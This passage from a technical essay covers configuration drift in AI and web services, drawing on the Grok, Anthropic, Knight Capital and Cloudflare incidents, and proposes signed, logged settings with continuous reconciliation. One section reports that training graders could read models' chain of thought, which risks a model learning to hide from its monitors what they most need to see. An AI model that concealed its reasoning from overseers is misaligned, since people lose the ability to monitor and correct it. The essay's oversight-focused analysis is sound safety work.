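The published prompts proved unreliable within two months. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, which unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions. xAI noticed the offensive answers the next morning. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot. By this account, nobody edited the prompt that night. A lost connection can similarly bring back an old fallback prompt without anyone editing it.

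The xAI incident was probably an unrecorded change. xAI presumably had a commit for the code update, but nothing public suggests that a current, approved prompt contained the old instructions. If an approved prompt in xAI's private repository did contain them, the incident was a recorded change with unexpected effects.

The gap in the published history also misled an experienced reader. On 10 July, Willison examined the published prompts and guessed that the main cause was an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Two days later, xAI instead blamed lines missing from the published prompts. If xAI had published no prompts, Willison would have had no text on which to base his plausible but wrong explanation.

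xAI did publish the prompt changes it made to Grok 4 the following week, so its manual process could work when somebody remembered to use it. Willison recommended that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

Outsiders could not make even this comparison for most other companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their frontier systems. Anthropic published prompts for its own apps and logged the updates. The institute counted four updates for Sonnet 3.5 and one each for five other models. Such a short list could mean that Anthropic seldom changed its prompts or that it seldom logged the changes. The institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of Grok's prompts,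 despite the gap in July.

### Misapplied changes

The best-documented case of a misapplied change comes from stock trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings on the broker Knight Capital in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight had written new code for a trading programme that was due to start on 1 August 2012. From 27 July, its staff installed the code in stages on seven of eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The seven updated servers sent orders carrying the flag to the new function, while the eighth sent them to Power Peg.

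Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It was supposed to stop once the market had filled the original order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop without retesting it. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

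The server may have had the wrong code for as long as five days before it did any harm. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned a "Power Peg disabled" error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have found the missed server.

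Knight's engineers made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. All eight servers then ran the same old code, and orders carrying the flag began to trigger Power Peg on those seven as well. Comparing the servers only with one another would then have shown no difference, but comparing them with the approved release would have shown eight wrong servers instead of one.

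The orders also carried the same kind of flag to every server, but the code that interpreted it differed between servers. A configuration digest that covered flag values but not the software version would have been identical on all eight machines, even before the repair.

#### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025 was harder to notice because most requests still got a usable answer. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in short pieces of text called tokens. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August unintentionally sent more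 short requests to those servers, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

The share of misrouted requests varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A low error rate can affect that many people. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of at least one error. But the routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to a wrong server was likely to return to it, and some users had far worse service than the average suggests.

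The long-context servers may well have had exactly the settings Anthropic intended. The fault was that they received short Sonnet 4 requests. If so, comparing each server with its own record would have found no difference. Detecting the fault would have required checking whether the server's configuration was authorised for a short Sonnet 4 request. The context c in the formal definition of completeness should therefore include the length of the request.

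This incident could be classified as a recorded change with unexpected effects, since the routing code, including its bug, presumably ran as written. If the record specifies which group of servers should handle each type of request, it is more useful to classify the incident as a misapplied configuration, because some requests got a configuration different from the one recorded for them. If the record doesn't specify this, it omits the setting that failed.

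Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September, and Bedrock after that.

Anthropic had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations, making spot checks and deploying changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about four questions in a 500-question test would be affected. Even if the model got all four wrong as a result, its score would fall by 0.8 percentage points, less than half the standard error of about 1.8 points for a model that normally scores 80%. Privacy controls also limited engineers'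 access to the conversations in which users had noticed problems. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

### Recorded changes with unexpected effects

Anthropic's servers had two other faults in the same weeks, which made the complaints harder to interpret. On 25 August the company deployed a misconfiguration to servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic did not say what share of traffic was affected.

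Anthropic describes the "misconfiguration" as a change that it deployed and later reversed. The approved settings probably contained the same mistake, in which case every server matched the record and there was no drift. If the servers instead had a value that differed from the approved one, the change was misapplied.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on 25 or 26 August. It traces back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32-bit numbers to save time. Different parts of the calculation could then rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

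The August code corrected the mismatch, so the engineers removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a separate bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic rolled the code back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled the code back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it never reproduced the bug there.

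The flag `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which is on by default, allowed the compiler to mix precisions. Few operators would think to list a compiler default in their configuration history, but this one helped determine which words the model could produce.

#### Claude Code in spring 2026

The three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 were also recorded but had unexpected effects. The lower default reasoning effort lasted 34 days, from 4 March to 7 April. The bug that repeatedly cleared old reasoning lasted 15 days, from 26 March to 10 April. The instruction to keep answers short lasted four days, from 16 to 20 April. Anthropic does not report the share of traffic each change affected, but says each affected a different slice of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

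Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in the product and let users change it back, so the change was hardly hidden. In its tests, the lower setting gave slightly less capable answers with much shorter waits. Surprisingly many users preferred the longer waits, but most users kept the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

The clearing bug took over a week to trace, partly because many Anthropic staff were using a version for testing new features instead of the one customers had. An internal experiment with message queues made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Staff and customers therefore had different effective configurations, both of which may have been fully recorded. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the exact public version.

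Anthropic called the idle sessions that triggered the bug a corner case, but Willison had 11 of them open and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new sessions. A test that starts a new session each time would not have triggered the bug.

Complaints don't always lead to a clear cause. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its coding agent, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the Codex team, reports several smaller problems rather than one large one, along with gradual shifts in behaviour that new features had encouraged. An operator should treat a rise in complaints as a reason to check its settings, but the settings may match the record.

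### How fast a bad configuration can spread

Two outages at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other businesses, show how little time there can be to catch a bad setting. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's staff were gradually increasing how much of each web request its security filter could inspect. An internal testing tool did not support the new size. Because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, staff switched it off through a global configuration system that had no staged rollout.

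Cloudflare deployed a configuration change at 08:47 UTC, and it had reached the whole network by 08:48. The change triggered a bug that had been in an older version of Cloudflare's software for years, and requests began to fail for customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Automated alerts fired at 08:50. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff reversed the change at 09:11 and service recovered a minute later. The bad setting was live for 25 minutes, so an hourly inspection of the servers would have had about a 42% chance of catching it.

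Cloudflare's outage of 18 November began with a change to database permissions. Every five minutes, a program queried that database to build a file for the company's bot detector, a machine learning model that scores how likely a request is to come from software. After the change, the query returned duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, the traits that the model uses, but the duplicates pushed it past the 200 that the servers could load.

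Only part of the database cluster had the new permissions at first, so the program sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led staff to suspect an attack. The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test detected them at 11:31 (Cloudflare, 2025). Staff had identified the file as the trigger by 13:37, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

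Both outages appear to be recorded changes with unexpected effects, but the November file is harder to audit. People had approved the program that generated it, but no one wrote or approved the file's contents, which varied from one run to the next. To establish afterwards which file a server used, an operator would need to have saved each version, or at least its hash, for comparison.

Some of the November failures produced no errors. Cloudflare's newer software crashed when it loaded the file, but its older software kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. The chat service with the 0.60 threshold could fail in a similar way. If its classifier started returning zero for every request, the filter would block nothing, even though all 400 servers still had the correct threshold.

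Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies how quickly configuration changes spread as the main thing the two outages had in common. Cloudflare released software in stages, with automatic checks between them, but configuration changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds. It planned to put configuration through the same process by the end of March 2026. Staging limits the damage from a bad value, but it lengthens the period in which the log has to list both the old and new values as authorised.

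### A departure from policy in OpenAI's training runs

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had departed from its own rules in training, not in a production service. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another model, scores the attempts. OpenAI's policy was that graders should not score a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model rewarded for its reasoning might learn to leave out what people monitoring it most need to see. OpenAI built a system to detect such grading automatically, ran it on past training runs and found that some graders had been able to read the reasoning.

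The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review also says that Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research examined a draft of OpenAI's findings and mostly agreed that the damage was probably small, but cautioned that OpenAI's tests could have missed a weak effect that still mattered, such as a model learning not to mention a rare but worrying goal.

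The training configuration departed from a policy, so the record of it may still have been accurate throughout. OpenAI checked stored history against a written rule and found violations in models it had already released. Operators of production services could use the same method if they save a configuration digest with each request. They could then search last year's traffic, even for a problem nobody had thought of at the time.

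### Detection times and missing cases

The table gives the time to detection and the time to a fix for each production incident. The Anthropic and Cloudflare times run from the deployment or the first errors.

| Incident | Class | How people noticed | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Unrecorded | Users, within hours | A few hours |
| Grok, July 2025 | Probably unrecorded | xAI, the next morning | 16 hours, when xAI disabled the bot |
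| Knight Capital, 2012 | Misapplied | Staff, when the market opened, up to 5 days after the missed installation | About 45 minutes of trading |
| Anthropic misrouting, 2025 | Misapplied | User reports; investigation after about 3 weeks | 30 days to the first fix, 42 or more to the last |
| Anthropic TPU misconfiguration, 2025 | Probably unexpected effects | Anthropic, within 8 days | 8 days |
| Anthropic token-selection bug, 2025 | Unexpected effects | Anthropic, within about 9 days; later user reports for Opus 3 | About 9 days for Haiku 3.5, 17 for Opus 3 |
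| Claude Code reasoning effort, 2026 | Unexpected effects | Users, soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code clearing bug, 2026 | Unexpected effects | User reports; over a week to find the cause | 15 days |
| Claude Code prompt line, 2026 | Unexpected effects | A broader set of evaluations, within 4 days | 4 days |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Unexpected effects | Automated test, after 3 minutes | About 3 hours for most traffic |
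| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Unexpected effects | Automated alerts, after 3 minutes | 25 minutes |

Cloudflare's software detected both outages in three minutes because a failed web request returns an error code, which a program can count. A misrouted request to Claude still returned an answer, so somebody had to judge whether it was worse than usual. The Grok incidents were much shorter than Anthropic's, probably because Grok's answers were offensive and appeared on a public network.

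These cases cannot show how often drift occurs, because the table includes only incidents that somebody noticed, traced to a cause and described publicly. Three published cases could equally come from three incidents, all detected and published, or from 300, if operators detected a tenth of them and published a tenth of those they detected.

Companies probably publish only a small share of these incidents. Anthropic says it does not typically release this much technical detail and did so in 2025 because the problems were so extensive and complex. Knight's losses were too large to conceal, and a regulator then investigated. The durations are also incomplete, because an incident has no end date until someone ends it. An override that an engineer forgot two years ago and that still runs today would have lasted longer than any incident in the table, but it would be missing because nobody knows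 about it.

Complaints are also more likely to reveal changes that annoy people. If an engineer forgets to reverse the chat service's emergency change to 0.80, the people whose requests get through have no reason to complain. None of the AI incidents in the table involves a weakened safety filter, which may mean that such changes are rare or only that users don't report them.

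## Allowing a change to take effect only after it is logged

An override that loosens a safety filter may never cause a complaint, so an operator can't count on finding it afterwards. The operator can try to prevent it by having servers reject any setting that lacks a valid signature and a log entry. Engineers then have to record a new value before it can take effect.

Zhao's proof that a log cannot demonstrate its own completeness assumes that changes can go unlogged. If every server checks that a change is logged before applying it, no unlogged change can take effect, so the proof does not apply. The auditor then needs evidence that every server ran the checking code, which hardware attestation can help provide.

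### From user data to settings

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) applies this order of events to private data. Its system, CORDE, runs an AI service inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's operator can't ordinarily read. When an AI agent in the TEE has to send a user's data out, for example in a web search, CORDE first writes the exact contents, the recipient and the reason to a log that the user can inspect. Under its "commit before disclosure" rule, the data may leave only after the log has confirmed the entry.

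The counterpart for settings is "commit before effect": a server may apply a setting only after the log has confirmed an entry for it. In the notation used earlier for completeness, whenever server s applies digest D(s, c, t) to a request with context c at moment t, the log must contain an entry e such that:

- digest(e) = D(s, c, t)
- the scope of e includes s and c
- committed(e) ≤ t
- start(e) ≤ t < end(e)

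A log entry that authorizes a threshold has to specify when that authorization ends, because the threshold will keep applying to millions of requests. CORDE doesn't need an end date, because a disclosure is a single event and CORDE's software releases each declared value only once.

CORDE's rule covers every way out of the TEE, including files that outsiders can read. The rule for settings must also cover every route in the operator's inventory. For example, a canary test on 20 servers needs a log entry for those servers before the test begins, and a fallback prompt in the application's code needs one before the team releases that code.

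Some systems that use a log don't require a change to be logged before it takes effect. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes checking the signature and policy on a tool's description before an AI agent may use the tool, then adding the description to a log. Running the tool doesn't depend on the log entry, so a tool that passes the check could run even if the log write failed.

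Shiina and colleagues tested their log-first ordering by making log writes fail and confirming that the corresponding messages were never sent. In their benchmark run, all 13,402 requests that reached the external tools matched log entries one to one. An operator could test settings similarly, by disconnecting the log and trying to change a threshold.

### The protocol step by step

Suppose the chat service's team wants to lower its threshold from 0.60 to 0.50.

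1. Propose. An engineer writes an entry with the new value, the classifier version it goes with, its scope, a version number and an expiry date. Without a scope, a value meant for one test server would be valid on all 400.
2. Approve. A colleague reviews that exact text. Without a review, one person can loosen the filter and every later check will still pass.
3. Sign. A signing service confirms the approval and signs the entry with a key the engineer doesn't hold. Without a signature, anyone who can write to the log can authorise a setting.
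4. Append. The log adds the entry to its history. If this step is missing, servers may run a properly approved value that no auditor can find.
5. Receive proof. The log returns evidence that it has added the entry. Otherwise a server can't distinguish a logged change from one whose log write failed.
6. Distribute. The configuration service sends out the value, signature and proof together. If the proof doesn't travel with the value, every server has to query the log during the rollout.
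7. Verify. Each server checks the signature, proof, scope, version number and expiry date. Without this check, the first six steps are only a policy, and a live override can ignore it.
8. Apply. The server loads the same bytes that it verified. If it reads the file again after the check, someone could replace the file in between.
9. Report back. The server sends the digest and version number of the setting now in force. Without a report, a stalled rollout looks finished, because the log contains 0.50 while some servers still apply 0.60.

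Vehicle makers also need to know what software each vehicle is running. In Uptane, a standard for vehicle software updates, a "version manifest" records the software currently installed on each of a vehicle's control units.

#### Proof of an entry

The proof usually relies on a Merkle tree. Software hashes each log entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash remains, which the log signs. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the server uses these hashes to recompute the root. For a log of 100,000 entries, the proof needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long, which is small enough to send with the setting.

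Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, often relies on a promise that a certificate will be logged, which is a weaker safeguard than logging it first. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, explains that the log signs this promise when it receives a submission and typically commits to adding the certificate within 24 hours. None of the browsers in the paper asks the log for proof that it added the certificate, partly because the request would reveal which sites a person visits.

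A configuration server has no browsing history to protect, so it can require proof that a change has been logged before applying it. If it accepted a promise to log the change instead, the new setting could be in force for a day before an auditor could see it, or stay hidden indefinitely if the log's operator broke the promise.

The log must also save the entry to permanent storage before it returns the proof. Shaw's weakened service lost decisions because its database confirmed them too early. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, measured how much this wait slows a log of AI policy decisions on one computer. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds, and throughput fell from about 27,000 records a second to about 242. That slowdown would be a serious problem for a log of every user request, but it hardly matters for settings, since even Meta's configuration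 system receives only several sets of changes a second at peak.

If a write fails, Beshane's software stops accepting records. Moving on to the next sequence number would leave a gap, and the software would later have to hide the gap or reject the log.

#### Where the check belongs

The check belongs in the library that loads a setting into the application's memory. If the check ran only in a helper program like Airbnb's, anyone who could edit the file that program writes to disk could still change the threshold. CORDE avoids a similar gap because its own library passes the recorded data to the recipient, so the application cannot alter the data after it is logged.

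For feature flags, the library must verify the signed rules and customer segments before it evaluates them. Even then, it cannot check a model or filter that a supplier replaces without changing its name.

### Precedents at Google and in Kubernetes

Google runs a check of this kind on Borg, the system that starts and manages jobs on its servers. According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, code must by default come from a defined place in the company's source repository. Any configuration supplied at deployment, including command-line flags and parameters, must go through the same review and submission process as code. The check happens before Borg gives a job the certificate it uses to identify itself to other services. A job that fails doesn't start, even if the employee who submitted it has permission to deploy.

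The check covers the settings a job starts with. Google's document doesn't extend it to values that a running job fetches later, so a threshold from a dynamic configuration service would need a separate control.

Google first ran the check in a monitoring mode that reported violations without blocking them. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that the operations team then spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. New projects now typically start with enforcement after a brief trial of the rules, but Lees and Chuvakin still advise organisations new to the method to begin by monitoring. That seems wise for the chat service, where a mistake in the checking rules could make all 400 servers reject a good setting.

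Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across a cluster of machines, supports similar checks through admission controllers, programs that can reject a change before the system accepts it. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* verifies signatures on container images, the packages that hold an application's code. By default, it covers only the parts of a cluster where it has been enabled.

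Settings are often stored outside the image, in a named set of values called a ConfigMap. When someone edits a ConfigMap, Kubernetes can update the copy that a running application reads. An application that watches for changes will pick up the new value, according to Kubernetes' *Updating Configuration via a ConfigMap*, but one that reads its settings only at start-up won't. An image could therefore pass its signature check and later run with a different threshold.

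Sigstore's *Example k8s admission controller for k8s manifest verification* comes closer to what the chat service needs. In its demonstration, Kubernetes rejects an unsigned ConfigMap, accepts a signed one, and then rejects a change to one of its values made without a new signature. The check covers changes after start-up, but only those made through Kubernetes. A prompt from a flag platform or a threshold from a separate configuration service never reaches the controller. The example also applies only to areas with a particular label, so anyone who can remove the label can switch off the check.

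An auditor should read the policy as well as confirm that a controller is installed. One sample policy from Kyverno, another admission controller, sets `ignoreTlog` to true, so an image needs a signature but no log entry. Kyverno's *Verify Manifest Integrity* policy checks signed deployment files but ignores the field for the number of copies to run, so that other teams can change it. That exception is reasonable for a copy count, but ignoring a safety threshold would allow unverified changes to it. The policy is also set to "Audit", a mode that reports violations without blocking them.

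### When servers and auditors see different logs

The server's check doesn't help an auditor who is reading a different log. Suppose the operator keeps two logs. The servers verify their settings against log A, which has an entry setting the threshold to 0.80, while auditors read log B, where the threshold has always been 0.60. Both logs have valid signatures and unbroken chains, and no server has applied an unlogged setting. This is called a split view.

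CORDE prevents it by giving each log an identity. The log's software generates a key pair inside a TEE and never releases the private key. Each instance of the AI service uses a single log for as long as it runs and reports that log's public key to users before they send any data. Users later use the same key to verify the records they read. For settings, the operator could build the log's public key into the server software, and an auditor could confirm that the servers' key matches the one on the auditor's copy of the log.

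Matching keys are enough only if nobody can use the private key to sign two conflicting histories. CORDE relies on the TEE to prevent this and assumes that the operator can't clone the log's protected state or roll it back. The operator of an ordinary log holds the private key and could sign one root for the servers and another for the auditors. Beshane acknowledges this weakness in the prototype and calls for external witnesses. A witness is an independent party that signs each new root after confirming that it extends the previous one. Servers could then require the witness's signature as well as the log's.

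Servers and auditors can also compare roots directly, but they need a channel that the operator does not control. *Fortress* (2026) explains that if users' messages pass through the server they are auditing, the server can alter the messages to hide the discrepancy. An auditor who looks up the servers' current root on the operator's own dashboard has the same problem.

Comparing roots also doesn't reveal an entry that is missing from every copy. In a formal analysis, Treitz found that ordinary Certificate Transparency can identify wrongdoers only if the log is honest. Having participants compare roots did not remove that condition, but collecting the signed promises that browsers had received and checking each one against the log removed it. An auditor of the chat service could similarly collect the proofs stored on a random sample of servers and look for the corresponding entries in the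 auditor's own copy of the log.

#### Reading the whole log

CORDE's second rule, "integrity and completeness", requires a successful read of a user's entries to return, unaltered, every entry committed before the read began. The log numbers each user's entries consecutively. The reader sends a random number, and the log returns a signed statement containing that number and the number of the user's latest entry, n. The reader then checks that entries 1 to n are all present.

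Suppose the chat service's log has 57 entries and the operator wants to hide the last three. The operator could send the auditor an old signed statement that ends at entry 54, but it wouldn't contain the auditor's random number. If the operator sends a fresh statement and withholds the three entries, the auditor sees the gap and the read fails.

Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid concealment that users could detect, so the deterrent depends on people reading the log, which these rules don't guarantee.

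### Old settings with valid signatures

A setting's signature and log entry remain authentic after the setting goes out of use. Suppose the chat service's team approved 0.80 as version 31 for a week-long trial last March, and the current setting is version 42. Someone who resends version 31 to the servers can supply a genuine signature and proof that it was logged.

The Update Framework, a specification for securing software updates, defines a rollback attack as presenting a client with files older than those it has already seen. To prevent this, the client saves the version numbers it has accepted and rejects lower ones. A server that applied the same rule to its configuration would reject version 31 after accepting version 42. To restore an old value, the team would have to reissue it as version 43, which would also leave a log entry for the rollback. Automatic rollback tools would have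 to do the same.

Version numbers don't protect a new server that has no saved number. They also don't protect a server that never receives version 43, because an attacker can keep sending it the same outdated file (a freeze attack). Expiry dates limit the damage in both cases, but short expiry times for every setting would require constant re-signing.

The Update Framework solves this with a small timestamp file that an automated process signs frequently. The signing key must stay online, but a thief could do little with it because it can't authorise new content. The more powerful keys can stay offline.

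For the chat service, the timestamp file might identify version 42 as current and expire after 15 minutes. If the update agent on one server crashed, that server would handle at most about 2,250 more requests before the expired timestamp showed that its settings might be out of date. This limit depends on the server's clock, which someone with enough access could set back.

Settings that are each valid can also be wrong in combination. A new classifier might need a threshold of 0.70 to block what the old one blocked at 0.60. If a service used the new classifier with the old threshold, each setting would have been approved but the combination would not. The Update Framework calls this a mix-and-match attack and prevents it with a snapshot file, which lists the versions that belong together.

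### Changes during an incident

The main objection to this design is that an on-call engineer can't always wait for a reviewer, as in the 02:10 incident with the classifier. An emergency route can skip the prior review and still log every change before it takes effect. This removes most of the delay, which comes from human approval. Writing the log entry takes milliseconds, and in a system like Airbnb's the servers pick up a new value about ten seconds later.

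The team can often avoid skipping the review by approving some alternatives in advance. It might sign and log a threshold of 0.70 and the previous version of the classifier, then let the on-call engineer activate either one with a short log entry. Swanda and colleagues describe a similar setup at Cisco, where each release of a filter is immutable and older releases remain available beside the new one. Cisco takes days to weeks to validate a new detection model, so it helps to have the old one ready. In the 02:10 incident, going back to the previous classifier might have solved the problem without loosening the threshold.

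If no prepared value fits, the engineer can sign an emergency entry alone, with a reason and a time limit. The servers should enforce the limit themselves and return to the last normally approved value when the time is up. Google's emergency route for Borg has some of these features. The developer must give a justification, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A check that runs at least daily looks for jobs deployed this way and alerts their owners. Google's document doesn't mention automatic expiry, so the owners apparently have to end the exception themselves.

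A colleague should review each emergency entry on the next working day. Any extension should need normal approval, because otherwise an engineer could renew a two-hour override indefinitely. The team can also limit the values available in an emergency, for instance by letting one person make the filter stricter but never raise the threshold above 0.85.

Expiry is also risky, because the servers will go back to blocking harmless questions if the classifier is still broken when the time limit runs out. The system should therefore warn the team beforehand. Blocking harmless questions is probably the better mistake for a safety filter, but automatic expiry could cause a second outage if the setting stops the service from crashing.

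### When the log is unreachable

While the log is down, nobody can commit a new setting, but users keep sending requests. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two policies for a similar failure. If an admission controller doesn't respond, the system either rejects the attempted change ("Fail", the default) or lets it through ("Ignore"). "Fail" is closer to CORDE's rule. Under "Ignore", someone who can overload the controller may be able to get an unsigned setting accepted.

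A server that rejects new settings still needs a rule for what to do with the one it already has. Once the timestamp file expires, the server can't confirm that its setting is still current. The table compares the server's options during a three-hour outage.

| Response | Effect on the chat service | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last valid setting | 10.8 million requests get the 0.60 threshold | An attacker who blocks the log can stop a stricter setting from arriving |
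| Switch to a stricter setting | The threshold falls to 0.50 and the filter blocks more harmless requests | The stricter value is itself drift unless the team has logged it in advance |
| Stop | The service rejects all 10.8 million requests | Anyone who can take down the log can take down the service |

For the chat service, a reasonable policy would be to keep 0.60 for a few hours and then switch to 0.50. Both values and the rule for switching should be in the log before any log outage. Each server should also save the time of its switch and report it once the log returns. Stopping makes more sense where wrong actions do more harm than a service outage, as they did at Knight Capital, but it also puts the most pressure on staff to build a way round the check.

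Some parts of the protocol still work during an outage. An emergency override can expire on time because its time limit is part of the signed entry. A newly started server can copy a setting from another server and verify its signature and proof, but it can't confirm that the setting is current.

A permanent loss of the log is more serious. CORDE keeps its log on several machines and needs enough of them, a quorum, to commit an entry. If too many machines fail for the quorum to recover, the replacement log has a new key and can't authenticate itself as the old one. The chat service's servers would then reject every new setting until the team released software containing the new key. Auditors would have to rely on copies of the old log saved elsewhere.

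### The 0.80 override under this protocol

With the log check in place, the engineer who enters 0.80 in the web portal at 02:10 has to give a reason, and the portal creates an emergency entry that expires at 04:10. The log commits the entry and returns a proof. Within half a minute, all 400 servers have verified the new value and reported it back.

At 03:00 a colleague fixes the classifier and, as before, the team closes the incident and forgets about the threshold. At 04:10 the threshold returns to 0.60 on every server. If one request in a thousand scores between the two values, about 4,200 requests that the filter should have blocked get through in those 70 minutes. The original override let through 86,400 a day for as long as it lasted. The reviewer who reads the entry the next morning can see who made the change, why, and that nobody ended it early.

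If an engineer tries to avoid the log by editing the file on a server's disk, the library rejects the new value because it has no valid signature. Resending last March's value of 0.80 to the servers fails the version check. But someone with administrator rights could replace the library with one that checks nothing. To catch that, the operator would have to compare the running configuration with the record or obtain hardware evidence of which software each server had loaded.

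## Comparing running configuration with the record continuously

Refusing unsigned settings protects only the servers that run the checking code. The operator therefore also needs to compare the settings servers are using with the record, and to do so repeatedly, because a server that matches the record now may not match it five minutes later. This repeated comparison, followed by an alert or a correction, is called reconciliation.

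Continuous comparison of running configuration with the record is a standard part of GitOps, in which a git repository contains a system's desired settings and software applies them. OpenGitOps, a project whose founding members include Amazon and Red Hat, sets out four principles. Operators describe the state they want, and they keep that description in a store with a complete, unalterable version history. Software agents fetch the description automatically. The agents also continuously observe the system's actual state and try to apply the desired one. An attempt can fail, so an operator that follows all four principles can still have drift.

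### The reconciliation loop

For the chat service with 400 servers, one pass of the loop has six steps:

1. Read the record. The reconciler, the program that runs the loop, fetches the newest signed commit and checks its signature. It then works out which configurations the log authorises at that moment, which may be more than one during a rollout.
2. Collect the effective configuration from the running process on each server.
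3. Put both sides in the standard form used for configuration digests.
4. Hash both sides and check whether the server's digest is among the authorised ones.
5. If it isn't, alert a person or restore the recorded value.
6. Save the result with the time, even if everything matched.

An auditor will need the saved records of comparisons that matched, because a month without alerts looks the same whether every comparison passed or the reconciler crashed on the second day. The list of servers to check should come from the load balancer, which sends them traffic. If the reconciler uses its own list, it will miss any server that someone forgot to add. If only 398 of 400 servers respond, the reconciler should report the other two as "unknown".

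The loop also needs an approved baseline. AWS warns that drift detection has nothing to compare against if the approved settings are in a wiki or someone's command-line history. AWS also recommends regularly comparing the development, test and production environments, which can reveal differences that built up over months. If the chat service's filter threshold is 0.60 in test and 0.80 in production, the team has been testing a stricter filter than its users get.

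#### Standard form

One server may store the threshold as the number 0.6 and another as the text "0.60". These mean the same thing but have different hashes. Before hashing, the software has to write every number in the same format, sort the settings by name and fill in any missing defaults.

Kubernetes can return a list in a different order from the one in git, which a comparison tool reports as a difference. For one such list, the documentation of Argo CD, an open-source GitOps tool for Kubernetes, suggests writing the entries in git in the order that Kubernetes prefers. Sorting every list before hashing would also stop the false alarms, but it would hide some real changes. For example, feature-flag rules take effect in order, so swapping two of them can give a customer a different prompt. Similarly, removing extra spaces is harmless around a threshold, but in a prompt it changes the text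 the model receives. The comparison tool should therefore sort a list only if its order has no effect, and it should hash prompts exactly as they are.

A hash shows that two configurations differ but not where. To find the difference, an engineer needs the standardised text from both sides, so each server should keep that text for at least a few days.

### Reading the process instead of the database

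A reconciler that compares git with the central configuration store compares two copies that don't directly affect requests. When the update agent on one server crashed in the earlier example, git and the store both contained 0.50 while the server went on applying 0.60, so the comparison would have passed every time. It would also miss a local override or a fallback value in the application's code.

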